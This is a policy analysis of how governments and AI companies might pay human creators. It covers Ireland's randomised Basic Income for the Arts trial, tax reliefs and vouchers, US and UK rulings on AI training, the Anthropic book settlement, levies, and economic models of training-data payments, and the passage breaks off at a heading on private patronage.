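If AI companies won't pay for human work that the public would miss, a government can pay for it directly. It then has to decide who is eligible, how to choose among applicants, how much to give and for how long, and whether work made with AI qualifies. Ireland tested one design in a randomised trial, paying 2,000 artists €325 a week from August 2022 to February 2026 and comparing them with about 1,000 who didn't get the payment.

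### Whom to pay

| Form of support | Who gets the money | What it encourages | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | An artist or company with a plan | Proposing projects that assessors like | Unpaid time spent on bids, and no income between projects |
| Multi-year funding | Mostly institutions | Keeping staff and planning ahead | Existing recipients hold the money and newcomers can't get in |
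| Commission | An artist making a particular work | Delivering what the client ordered | Officials' taste decides what people make |
| Basic income | An artist, with no project attached | Spending more time on art | Some recipients would have made the same work anyway |
| Production tax relief | A company that spends money locally | Moving production to the country | The productions would have come anyway |
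| Audience voucher | A buyer | Making what voucher holders want | The buyers would have paid for it themselves |

Competitive bursaries and basic incomes can cost about the same per artist. In one round of bursaries, the Arts Council, Ireland's public arts funder, gave 258 artists a total of €4.3 million (Connaught Telegraph's *Five Mayo artists awarded funding through bursary award scheme* (2026)). That is about €16,700 each, close to the €16,900 for a year of basic income. Grants also open to organisations tend to be larger. The council's Arts Grant Funding scheme gave 220 organisations and individuals €17.2 million, or about €78,000 each (Connaught Telegraph's *Five Mayo recipients of Arts Grant Funding Scheme* (2026)).

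Whichever of these forms a funder uses, it wants additionality, meaning creative work that would not have existed without the support. Additionality is especially hard to see in tax reliefs and vouchers, because the government pays for whatever companies or buyers choose.

### Tax reliefs and vouchers

A production tax relief refunds part of what a film or games company spends in the country. Its cost for each extra euro of spending is

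cost per extra euro = rate of relief ÷ share of spending that is additional

If studios spend €500 million under a 25% tax relief but would have spent €400 million without it, the relief costs €125 million and brings in €100 million of extra spending. Each extra euro therefore costs the government €1.25. A consultant who credited the relief with all €500 million would put the cost at €0.25 per euro. The first thing to check in an evaluation of a film tax relief is therefore its estimate of what studios would have spent without it. Even the extra €100 million might otherwise have been spent in a neighbouring country, in which case the relief has moved film-making without increasing it.

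AI also raises the question of which spending a tax relief should cover. Suppose a studio can pay effects artists 100 for a shot, or pay 40 for AI tools and 45 for artists to finish the result, a total of 85. A 30% relief on all spending keeps the AI version cheaper, at 59.5 against 70. A 30% relief on wages alone brings the AI version to 71.5 and the all-artist version to 70, so the studio uses artists for the whole shot. The Irish Government's *Ministers O’Donovan and McConalogue announce details of Budget 2026* lists a visual effects change to Section 481, the country's film tax credit. The choice of which spending to cover matters most for effects work, because AI can already do much of it.

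Vouchers give the money to audiences. An 18-year-old who would have spent 60 on books anyway can buy them with a voucher for 100 and keep their own 60, so only the other 40 is sure to pay for extra culture. A government can measure the voucher's effect by comparing the total cultural spending of people born just before and just after the eligibility cut-off date.

In ArtsJournal's *Should we subsidize arts consumers, art producers, or neither?* (2025), Rushton recalls that France gave young people culture vouchers, and that they spent most of them on manga. Rushton was replying to two American researchers, Noonan and Woronkowicz, who had suggested turning part of institutions' grants into vouchers so that audiences could direct public money. Rushton objects that officials would still have to decide what a voucher can buy, and therefore what counts as art.

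The list of what a voucher can buy is now harder to write because so many new ebooks contain AI text. A voucher for "books" would pay for some AI output unless shops could identify it. A voucher for live events would avoid this problem but would not help novelists or illustrators.

### Choosing by merit, need or lottery

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts scheme chooses recipients by lottery from applicants who prove that they are professional artists. Random selection was the least popular option in a public consultation. Of 17,000 responses, 47% favoured choosing by economic need, 37.5% by merit and 14% at random, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*.

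Still, a polished application doesn't improve anyone's chances in a lottery, which matters more now that AI can write one. Officials can also limit detailed checks to the people they draw, so extra AI-written applications take up little of their time.

A need test directs money to poorer artists but creates a cliff edge. If the limit is 25,000, an artist earning 24,000 gets the full payment and one earning 26,000 gets nothing. Creatives Rebuild New York, an initiative funded by private foundations, paid 2,400 artists in New York State $1,000 a month for 18 months. It selected them using a need test and a lottery, in which applicants from groups such as disabled people, carers and ethnic minorities had more than one entry. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (Noonan and Woronkowicz, 2026) reports that fewer than 8% of the applicants who went through verification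 failed it, and that staff found one fraud ring of five applications.

### How good the Irish trial was

A lottery also makes a scheme much easier to evaluate, since chance decides who gets the money. Ireland's culture department randomly chose 2,000 recipients and a control group of 1,000 from 8,206 eligible applicants. Both groups filled in long surveys every six months, and the control group received €650 a year for doing so. After a year, 99% of recipients and 97% of the control group were still taking part.

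However, the groups weren't perfectly matched. *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024) reports that 27 people turned down a place in the paid group and 408 turned down one in the control group. The department drew replacements, but people willing to answer 80 questions for €650 a year may differ from those who refused. Participants also knew which group they were in before they took the first survey.

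The researchers used difference-in-differences to correct for the groups' different starting points. Recipients' weekly hours of work outside the arts fell from 8.4 to 6.4 in the first year, while the control group's rose from 9.6 to 10.3, so the estimated effect is a fall of 2.7 hours a week.

This method can't correct for participants slanting their answers. Nearly all the results are self-reported, and, as Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge, participants had a reason to give answers that would keep the scheme going.

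### What the payment changed

The table shows recipients compared with the control group. The two-year figures come from Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025).

| Outcome | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on creative practice | +8 | +11 |
| of which making work | +3.5 | +5.3 |
| New works completed in six months | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Monthly spending on practice | +€550 | +€250 |
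| Felt depressed or downhearted | −6 percentage points | −15 percentage points |
| Felt anxious | −8 percentage points | −16 percentage points |

Part of these large effects comes from the control group doing worse. The share of the control group who hadn't worked in the arts in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% over two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. So the payment seems to have kept people in the arts who would otherwise have dropped out. The control group's decline began just as ChatGPT appeared, but pandemic support was also ending and prices were rising. The department recorded each participant's art form, so it could check whether writers and illustrators in the control group fared worse than dancers.

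In the first year, recipients reported spending about eight more hours a week on their practice and one more on leisure, but only 2.7 fewer on outside work. The survey found no change in sleep, housework, care, exercise or volunteering, which leaves about six hours a week unexplained. Several reductions too small to detect statistically could add up to six hours, or recipients may have overstated how much they worked. They probably did spend more time on their practice, but the increase was probably smaller than reported.

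Recipients' income from art rose by more than €500 a month relative to the control group, while their other earnings fell by about €280 and their welfare payments by €100, according to the Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. The yearly totals in the same press release imply a gain from art of only about €300 a month. If these figures are before expenses, artists' extra spending on materials and studios may have used up most of the gain.

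Artists who received payments in New York also spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work. But their earnings from both fell, as Throsby's model predicts for people who prefer making art to earning more money. The New York study is weaker evidence than the Irish trial because it matched recipients with similar unselected applicants afterwards. The payments also ran for a shorter time, and 18 months may be too little for a new body of work to start selling.

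### Most of the €1.39 is wellbeing

The Irish government's best-known result is that society gained €1.39 for every €1 of public money. The consultancy Alma Economics calculated it. Adding up the yearly figures gives this breakdown for the whole pilot up to 2025:

| | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Improved wellbeing of recipients | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra income from art | 21.8 |
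| Lost income from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in income | 0.9 |
| **Total benefits** | **100.4** |
| **Net cost to the state** | **72.0** |

The net cost is what remains after subtracting €35.7 million in tax and €6.5 million in welfare savings. (The press release gives the cost before these deductions as €105 million, but its yearly figures add up to €114 million. The ratio uses the net cost, so this discrepancy doesn't change it.)

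Wellbeing gains account for 80% of the benefits, and without them the return is €0.28 per €1. The scheme's benefits cover its cost if the true value of those gains is at least 65% of the estimate.

A more serious difficulty is that the wellbeing gains, which make up four-fifths of the measured return, went to the people who received the money. Cleaners given an extra €325 a week would probably feel less anxious too, which is Frey's objection to treating artists' poverty as a reason for arts funding. Other people benefit through the value to audiences, at about €0.24 per €1. That figure rests on willingness-to-pay estimates and shares their weaknesses, and it may leave out the value to people who like having artists around but never go to see their work.

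Ireland could test whether artists benefit more than other low-paid workers by paying the same amount to a random sample of those workers. If their wellbeing improved as much as the artists' did, the case for paying only artists would have to rest on the value of their art. Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, praise the trial's rigour but point out that it didn't measure outcomes such as homelessness or use of health services, which a payment might reduce, also saving public money.

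### How much and for how long

Like the pilot, the permanent scheme pays 2,000 people €325 a week, or €33.8 million a year. Casey (2026), in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*, reports an allocation of €34.4 million for the first full year. Recipients pay income tax on the money, and the welfare system counts it as earnings.

Artists report that they can't live on the payment alone, so it works as a supplement. Ireland could double it for the same money by halving the number of recipients. In a second programme, Creatives Rebuild New York paid artists a salary of $65,000 a year for two years. The Rockefeller Institute's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts* found that 86% of those surveyed could meet their basic needs on it. Each salary costs more than five of the initiative's $1,000-a-month payments.

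Ireland's rate has stayed at €325 since 2022. Praxis, the artists' union, wanted it to rise with inflation, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). If the rate stays fixed until 2029 and prices rise by 3% a year from 2022, €325 will then buy what €264 bought in 2022.

Each recipient gets three years of payments, followed by a three-month taper (Irish Government's *Minister O'Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*). They then cannot take part in the next round. In *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*, Baker (2026) complains on behalf of basic income campaigners that the scheme is "permanent" for the state but not for the artists. Rotating recipients spreads the money more widely, but the control group's experience suggests that some artists will leave the arts once their payments stop.

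The new scheme has also started slowly. Loughlin (2026), in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’*, reports that only 780 applicants had been cleared by mid-October 2026 and another 450 heard in November. Baker puts the total at 1,247 out of more than 10,000 applicants, with the remaining places on hold until officials have dealt with all appeals. Payments will be backdated to September, but recipients still have to cover their rent until the money arrives.

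### Whether AI-assisted work qualifies

Under the Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*, officials reject any application if they find that the applicant used AI to fill in the form or to create evidence of a career. The guidelines contain no rule about AI in the art itself.

That omission is defensible, because a basic income pays for a person's time, and a composer who uses AI to tidy up a recording is still composing. A rule against using AI would also be very hard to enforce on 2,000 people who don't have to deliver any particular work. But a funder can specify in a commission contract which parts a person must make, and can check how a project grant's budget is divided between people and tools.

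AI complicates the evaluation because the pilot counted new works, and an illustrator with an image generator can finish fifty in an afternoon. If recipients use AI more than other artists do, perhaps because they have more time to experiment, the next evaluation could find a large rise in output that has little to do with human effort. Evaluators should therefore ask survey respondents how much of each work they made themselves, and give more weight to hours worked than to the number of works.

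### Does public money replace private money?

The Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts* found no effect from the pilot on the price of commissions or the amount of unpaid work, after one year or after two. Artists' income from art went up, so on average public money didn't replace what buyers were paying. These results go against critics' worry that clients will pay artists less once the state supports them.

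This is good evidence about a small, anonymous scheme. The department kept the pilot's recipients anonymous partly so that nobody would treat them differently when they competed for jobs. A festival couldn't offer a musician a lower fee because of a payment it didn't know about, but it can under the permanent scheme, which publishes recipients' names. Sanders and Piggott also suggest that a permanent payment may attract more people to the arts, and more competition for the same commissions would push fees down for everyone, including artists who lost the draw.

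The trial can't show whether grants to institutions replace donations, because it paid only individuals. A funder could check by comparing donations to theatres that narrowly won a grant with donations to theatres that narrowly missed one.

### Insiders and unseen work

Random selection prevents favouritism only among the people who are allowed into the draw. Applicants to the pilot needed two pieces of evidence of a career, and two rejected grant applications or a website could count. Applicants to the new scheme need three from a stricter list. Three recent Arts Council awards are enough, but a portfolio doesn't count. People who have already won public money can therefore enter the draw most easily. Graduates without a career yet can compete for at most 100 places.

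Some test of who counts as an artist is necessary, or anyone with a creative hobby could claim €16,900 a year. Using official occupation data instead would exclude a different group. *Basic Income for Artists Programs* compared New York's applicants with US labour statistics and found that the statistics under-represented artists from marginalised communities and in less commercial disciplines. The New York scheme asked reviewers to check whether applicants were artists without judging how good they were, and it sent artists to find people who wouldn't normally apply.

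Institutional funding is easier to criticise for favouring insiders. In the ArtsJournal exchange, Bill Ivey, a former head of the US National Endowment for the Arts, describes a closed system in which producers and experts set the aims and then have to persuade only a handful of officials. He thinks this has led to a chronic oversupply of many kinds of art.

A rough calculation suggests that many of the extra works made under the Irish basic income had a small audience or none. Each recipient made an extra 3.6 to 3.9 works every six months, which comes to about 15,000 extra works a year, at a net public cost of about €1,400 each. If the whole estimated value to audiences came from these works, it would average less than €400 per work. They may still be worth funding, because a work can be a sketch for a better one, and a novel may take longer than three years to reach readers. But a funder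 that cares about audiences should spend some of its money on exhibitions, tours and publication, because paying for more work doesn't guarantee that anyone will see it.

### Reaching artists who have lost commissions

Multi-year funding mostly reaches orchestras, theatres and museums, whose live work AI threatens least. It helps an illustrator only if those institutions commission illustrations. Film tax relief reaches effects and storyboard artists through their employers, but a relief on all spending also makes it cheaper to replace them with AI.

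A basic income can reach an illustrator directly, and it may matter more to someone who has lost their clients than the Irish averages suggest. The average Irish recipient did less than nine hours a week of outside work to begin with, so they had little to give up. In Throsby's model, the illustrator who lost commercial commissions and now works in a shop for 20 an hour has 667 hours a year for graphic novels. A payment of 16,900 would reduce what they need to earn from 30,000 to 13,100 and, ignoring tax, increase those hours to 1,793.

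But the illustrator has to win a place first, and with 2,000 places for more than 10,000 applicants, most people miss out. Someone who loses their clients in 2027 has also missed the 2026 application window, and the next round of payments starts in 2030. By then, contracts from before the loss may be too old to count as evidence, since most proofs must date from the last three years. Holding back a few hundred places to fill each year would shorten the wait, and accepting older evidence from people who can document a fall in income would let them use those contracts.

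Freelance copywriters, whose losses are clearest, would probably not qualify as artists. The New York scheme, for example, excluded purely commercial work such as wedding photography. A government that wants to help such workers will need to use ordinary unemployment support or retraining.

Public commissions replace the lost demand most directly. If a ministry spends 1 million a year on pictures for schoolbooks, hospitals and libraries, at 2,000 each, it buys 500 pictures and replaces the whole commission income of about 55 illustrators who used to earn 18,000 a year from such work. The same million would pay a basic income to 59. The cost per artist is nearly equal, but the public also gets 500 pictures from the commissions, while artists on a basic income can choose what to make. Commissions add no demand if the institutions would have hired illustrators anyway, so the ministry should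 pay only for pictures beyond what each institution bought in previous years.

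## Designing payments from AI companies to creators

Taxpayers fund grants and basic incomes, while AI companies earn money from models trained on creators' work. Many creators therefore want the companies to pay. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Form of payment | Path of the money | Who sets the price | What decides each creator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | AI company to publisher, label or creator | The two parties | The creator's contract |
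| Collective licence | AI company to collecting society to members | The society and the company | The society's rules |
| Statutory payment | AI company to a society named in law to creators | A tribunal or regulator | The law, or the society's rules |
| Levy | AI company to a public fund to eligible creators | Parliament | The fund's rules |

Rightsholders can refuse an individual licence and can usually stay out of a collective one. Under a statutory right to payment, they cannot refuse, but the company must pay for using their work. A levy applies whether or not the company used any particular work. This avoids arguments about what a model learned from whom, but some of the money will go to people whose work no company used.

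### Who has to pay under current law

A company needs a licence only if the law would otherwise forbid the copying. In the United States this depends on fair use, a rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November that the courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training.

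In June 2025, two judges in the same California court ruled on whether AI companies could lawfully train on copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup found that Anthropic could lawfully train its chatbot Claude on them but had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour, although it too had used pirated books. He added that the authors who sued could have won with better evidence, as Dai and colleagues point out. Both rulings were limited to the facts of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

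The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked evidence of market dilution, which can hurt a thriller writer even if no AI-made thriller copies a line of their work. Chhabria thought this harm could defeat a fair use defence. Alsup disagreed, comparing the argument to a complaint about schools teaching children to write. Authors now have better evidence, since revenue per human-written genre novel on Amazon fell in 2025, though AI may not have been the cause. They may also have to show that training on their own books caused the harm. Meta could reply that a model trained on other novels would have diluted the market just as much.

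The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against an AI company in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The case concerned 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise points of law, and Ross meant its tool to compete with Westlaw, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The court's reasoning should worry generative AI companies facing copyright claims, according to Madigan (2026) in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*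 notes. Ross wanted Westlaw's customers, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel seldom replaces that novel.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. A creator who opts out can demand payment, but the company can choose not to use the work. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for creators to be paid.

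Britain's copyright act exempts data analysis only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain normally needs permission. But this protection is limited. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its main training claim against the AI company Stability AI because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also held that the finished model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

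### What companies have paid

The largest payment so far came from the *Bartz* case, in which Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, and the judge rejected objections that it was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). Other objectors thought the lawyers were getting too much (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026).

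Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book to settle piracy claims. Alsup had already found the training itself lawful, so the figure isn't the market price of training on a book. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book for $15, it would have spent about $7 million, or 0.5% of the settlement, and under Alsup's ruling it would have owed the authors nothing more. An author who splits the $3,000 equally with a publisher gets a single payment of $1,500 before legal fees. The settlement also left out books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, including many self-published ones.

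Voluntary licences give a better idea of what training data is worth to a willing buyer. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a book for a three-year licence. Half would go to the author, or about $830 a year. In music, Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025 and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later, but none of the companies published the sums, so musicians whose recordings the deals cover can't check whether their share is fair.

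Stock-image libraries spread their payments across many more people, so each person gets much less. Shutterstock earned about $104 million in 2023 from licensing data to AI developers, and its Contributor Fund passes on part of that kind of income. If it passed on a fifth, divided equally among 700 million images, each image would earn about 3 cents, and a photographer with 5,000 images would get about $150 a year. Chaimanowong warns that sharing money out by number of works also encourages people to upload AI images to collect a bigger share.

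### Setting a price for everyone

Individual licences work when an AI company needs a limited collection from a few owners. A company that trains on much of the web would have to find and negotiate with millions of people. According to Liang and Lu, the economist Joshua Gans argues that licensing in advance isn't feasible for such large models. He suggests allowing the training and letting harmed rightsholders claim compensation afterwards. But a freelance illustrator probably couldn't afford to sue.

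A collecting society can negotiate once for all its members, but if it needs creators' consent, it can't license the work of those who never joined. A statutory payment covers everyone. American law has long had similar schemes, which let companies use songs, recordings and television broadcasts in certain ways without the owner's consent if they pay a regulated fee. Organizations such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective, for songs, and SoundExchange, for recordings, collect and distribute much of this money.

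Dai and colleagues point out that a regulator can set a price fairly easily while the work still has other buyers, for example by looking at what readers pay for a novel. If AI training became the main use of new writing, the regulator would have no outside price to copy and would have to guess how much a work improves a model.

Deciding each creator's share is at least as hard. The approach that sounds fairest, paying for each AI output according to the works that influenced it, requires knowing which works those were. One method, Data Shapley, averages how much a supplier's data improves the model when added to every possible combination of the other suppliers' data. An exact calculation could require training a model on every combination of suppliers, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten suppliers and more than a million for twenty. Chaimanowong describes faster approximations but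 notes that researchers still dispute whether one popular type works for large models.

Copyright protects what an artist expresses in a particular work, not their style. A rule that paid only for outputs that infringe copyright would therefore give nothing to an illustrator whose clients now generate pictures in their style. A payment for training, or a levy, can compensate that illustrator.

### A levy worked through

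Many European countries already charge a levy on phones and blank discs to compensate creators for private copying. An AI levy could work in a similar way:

money for creators = rate × national AI revenue − administration

If AI companies earn 2 billion a year from customers in a country, a 3% government levy on that revenue would raise 60 million. If administration takes 10%, 54 million would remain for 60,000 eligible creators, or 900 each if they share it equally.

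Dividing the money by use gives very different results. Suppose the 1% of creators whose work is used most account for 40% of use, the next 9% for another 40%, and everyone else for the remaining 20%.

| Creators | Equal shares | By use | Half equal, half by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 600 | 900 | 36,000 | 18,450 |
| Next 5,400 | 900 | 4,000 | 2,450 |
| Other 54,000 | 900 | 200 | 550 |

None of these rules helps an ordinary illustrator much. The illustrator whose clients switched to AI for a third of their commissions lost 6,000 a year. Paying that amount to all 60,000 creators would require a rate of 20%. But the original 54 million would be enough to pay 6,000 each to 9,000 creators, if the fund could identify those who had lost that much.

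"Use" also needs a definition. A fund could rely on existing sales and royalty records, which are cheap to check, but these favour people who are still selling well and may completely miss illustrators who work on commission. A fund meant to compensate for lost work would do better to use several years of tax returns, which show whose income has fallen, though not whether AI was the reason.

Companies can also dispute what counts as national AI revenue. A company that adds an AI assistant to an office package and raises the monthly price from 10 to 13 might count only the extra 3 as AI revenue. If it kept the price at 10, it might count nothing. The law would need a fixed rule for such bundles. Companies may also pass some or all of the levy on to customers, including designers who pay for AI tools.

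### How payment can remove a creator's sales

Paying for training data can also change how a company treats the people who supply it. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells human-made pictures and also runs an AI trained on them, as Shutterstock does. In this model, compulsory payment can make creators richer even as they lose sales.

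The model has a stronger creator, a weaker creator, and buyers with a range of tastes. A picture that perfectly matches a buyer's taste is worth 70 to that buyer if the stronger creator made it and 40 if the weaker one did. A human-made picture is worth less the further it is from the buyer's taste. An AI trained on both creators' work can match any taste, and its pictures are worth 55 to every buyer. The platform sets one price for all human-made pictures and another for AI pictures, and it gives creators 30% of the revenue from their own sales. The results below come from the paper's equations, using values from its charts scaled up here to 1,000 buyers.

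| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with compulsory payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | 27.50 | 35.10 | 62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | 55 | 55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | 1,031 | 516 | 7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | 3,506 | 3,675 | 9,038 |
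| Platform's profit | 10,588 | 42,892 | 38,894 |

The argument runs as follows.

1. It costs the weaker creator 516 a year to stay on the platform. If their income falls below that, they leave and take their training data with them.
2. Losing that data would make the AI worse and harder to use, and the platform would earn much less.
3. Without payment for training, sales are the creator's only income. The platform therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures at 35.10, low enough for the weaker creator to sell 49 and just cover their costs.
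4. Under compulsory payment, the platform has to share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. The weaker creator's half is 7,631, so they stay even if they sell nothing.
5. The platform no longer needs to protect those sales. It raises the price of human-made pictures to 62.50, more than anyone will pay for the weaker creator's work, and most buyers switch to AI.

The AI is equally good and costs the same with or without training payments. Only the price of human-made pictures changes. Creators gain and buyers lose, because buyers pay more for human-made pictures and the platform charges them the full 55 that an AI picture is worth to them. As the AI improves, the stronger creator also loses more sales. Once AI pictures are worth 70, neither creator sells anything and both earn only training payments.

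In this example the platform earns less when it pays creators, so it wouldn't choose to pay them. Luo and colleagues show that it would if creators' costs of staying were high enough, because relying on sales to keep them would then require lower prices.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that creators can withdraw their training data when they leave. If the platform keeps the right to use old pictures forever, it has less reason to protect anyone's sales, even without payment. The result also assumes that AI is easy to use. In the example, the weaker creator would start selling again only if getting the right AI picture took effort that buyers valued at about 36 or more.

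A model with two creators also overstates how much the platform needs each of them. A real library with hundreds of thousands of contributors would lose little if one left, so it has little reason to protect any individual's sales. Compulsory payment would therefore remove less protection than the table shows. The mechanism also applies only to a company that sets the price of human work. OpenAI can't raise the price of an illustrator's commissions, so a levy on its revenue wouldn't displace the illustrator in this way.

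Where the mechanism applies, a ministry has to decide whether to protect creators' income or their sales. A photographer may be content to live on training payments, but Luo and colleagues leave open whether such payments would keep people making new work, and a buyer who wanted a human-made picture would face a higher price. A collecting society that negotiates with a stock library should therefore ask for a say in how the library prices and displays human work, as well as a share of its AI revenue.

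### The originality penalty

Dai and colleagues use the term "originality penalty" for a dominant AI company's underpayment of original creators. They measure it by how much less work those creators do.

Suppose each unit of an original creator's work is worth 100 to the AI company. The first unit costs the creator about 10, the second about 20 and so on, so 10 units are worth doing. To get all 10, the company would have to pay 100 for each and would make no profit. If it offers 50, the creator does 5 units and the company earns 5 × (100 − 50) = 250, the most it can get. The creator then does half as much work as would be best for the two together.

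Conventional work is different because each extra piece repeats much of what the company already has. A second report of the same event, for instance, adds little to the first. In a crowded field of similar creators, the value of an extra piece falls roughly with the square of the amount bought. By the equations, the company then buys about 79% of the best amount (the cube root of one half). Holding back saves the company less here, because there is little effort to buy in the first place and the first part of it is very valuable.

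The penalty means that original creators' effort falls further short of what would be best than conventional creators' effort does, not that original creators get a lower price per unit. The model also defines good work as whatever brings the AI closer to the best answer to a user's request, which suits reporting and reference works better than poetry.

Dai and colleagues propose a collecting society that negotiates for all creators and charges in two parts. In the example, the society would charge the company the full 100 per unit, so the creator makes 10 units. It would then give the company a fixed rebate.

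| | Company sets the price | Society charges 100 with a rebate of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 5 | 10 |
| Company pays | 250 | 750 |
| Creator's cost | 125 | 500 |
| Creator's gain | 125 | 250 |
| Company's gain | 250 | 250 |

The creator's gain doubles and the company loses nothing. Without the rebate, the company would have no reason to buy at a price of 100.

This result assumes that the society knows every creator's costs and originality and always acts in creators' interest. Real societies know much less, and their most powerful members may prefer rules that reward volume. In the United States, creators would probably also need an exemption from competition law to bargain together. The proposal still shows why a society should do more than save on paperwork. If it only passes on whatever price a dominant company offers, original creators will do too little work.

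### A bonus for works that earn enough

Chaimanowong proposes a scheme that a platform could run without knowing which works are AI-made. The platform would pay a fixed bonus to every work, AI-made or not, that earns at least a set amount from its audience.

A bonus for works whose earnings reach a threshold can still favour human work. Works in a niche flooded by AI each earn too little to qualify, but works in a neglected niche can earn enough, and the bonus makes it worthwhile for people who understand that niche to make them by hand. The threshold also stops people from collecting bonuses on thousands of works that nobody wants.

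In one simulation, audiences had two main tastes, and a poorly trained AI did a bad job of serving people with unusual versions of those tastes. The platform could have made a profit of at most 0.90 per consumer.

| Threshold | Bonus | Platform's revenue | Profit after bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.862 | 0.806 |
| 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.877 | 0.789 |

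The scheme raised profit by about 3% at the higher threshold. Lowering the threshold increased revenue by less than it increased bonus payments.

A second simulation trained a new AI on the platform's content in each of ten rounds. Without bonuses, the content drifted to a midpoint between the two tastes, which hardly anyone wanted. The best scheme prevented this and raised total profit by about 8%.

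Paying bonuses stops benefiting the platform once AI serves neglected audiences well enough. In a simpler example, half the audience wants something that AI tends to neglect. The platform gains from paying bonuses if 10 or 15% of AI output serves that half, but at 20% it does better to pay nothing and let everyone use AI. Current tools may already serve many niches too well for a platform to start such a scheme voluntarily.

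Even where it works, the money comes from the platform and goes to works that are already popular, so a beginner whose first comic finds 50 readers gets nothing. Bots that inflate plays could also push worthless tracks over the threshold, so a music service would need to remove fraudulent streams before paying anyone.

### Small payments and large rightsholders

Critics object that payments from AI companies will be too small to matter. The sums above support this for most creators, who would get 3 cents an image from a stock library or 200 a year from a levy divided by use. If each payment also costs 20 to process, that takes a tenth of the 200. A levy of 54 million could still pay for a lot if it were spent in fewer, larger payments, such as 27,000 public commissions at 2,000 each. Creators who see the payment as a debt for the use of their work may reasonably object, because the money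 would go to whoever won a commission and not to everyone whose work the companies used.

Large rightsholders may also take most of the money. An AI company that wants a million songs would rather deal with three record labels than with thousands of musicians. If a label receives 10 million and its contracts give musicians 20%, the musicians share 2 million, or less if the label first deducts advances it has paid them.

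The law can set the split between labels and musicians. When digital radio services in the United States play recordings under a statutory licence, half the royalty goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. SoundExchange pays the artists' share directly, so the label can't withhold it. The same rule for AI payments would give the musicians in the example 5 million instead of 2 million. Labels might respond by offering smaller advances, but musicians with old contracts would gain immediately.

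### Small AI firms and training abroad

A minimum licence fee of 5 million would be trivial to the largest AI companies but would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns 10 million. Licensing could therefore protect the biggest companies from competition, especially if they also sign exclusive deals. A levy avoids most of this problem because it rises with revenue, and it can exempt the first 10 million of revenue. At 3%, a firm earning 12 million would pay 60,000, or 0.5% of its revenue, while one earning a billion would pay almost the full 3%. The law would have to treat companies under common ownership as one, or large firms would split themselves up to claim the exemption many times.

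Exempting small firms from payment doesn't protect them from lawsuits. Ross closed in 2021, five years before it lost its appeal against Thomson Reuters, citing the cost of the court fight. A fee known in advance might have cost it less than the lawsuit. Developers who give models away are harder to charge because they may have no revenue. A levy could instead apply to companies that sell services built on those models.

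If a country charges for training, companies may train elsewhere, and the Getty case shows how hard it can be for a rightsholder to challenge this. A charge on sales to customers in the country is much harder to avoid because it applies wherever the training took place. The EU takes a similar approach to opt-outs. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the act's preamble says this requirement should apply even to training done abroad.

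Companies can still withhold a product from a small market, and their home governments may retaliate with tariffs. A country with few customers will have more bargaining power if it acts with its neighbours.

A country that collects money from foreign AI companies also has to decide whether foreign creators should get a share. If the payment is a copyright royalty, international treaties generally require the country to treat foreign authors like its own, so much of the money could go abroad if its people mostly read and watch imported work. Cultural grants funded by a tax are easier to reserve for residents, but they do not pay creators for the use of their work.

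## Using private patronage

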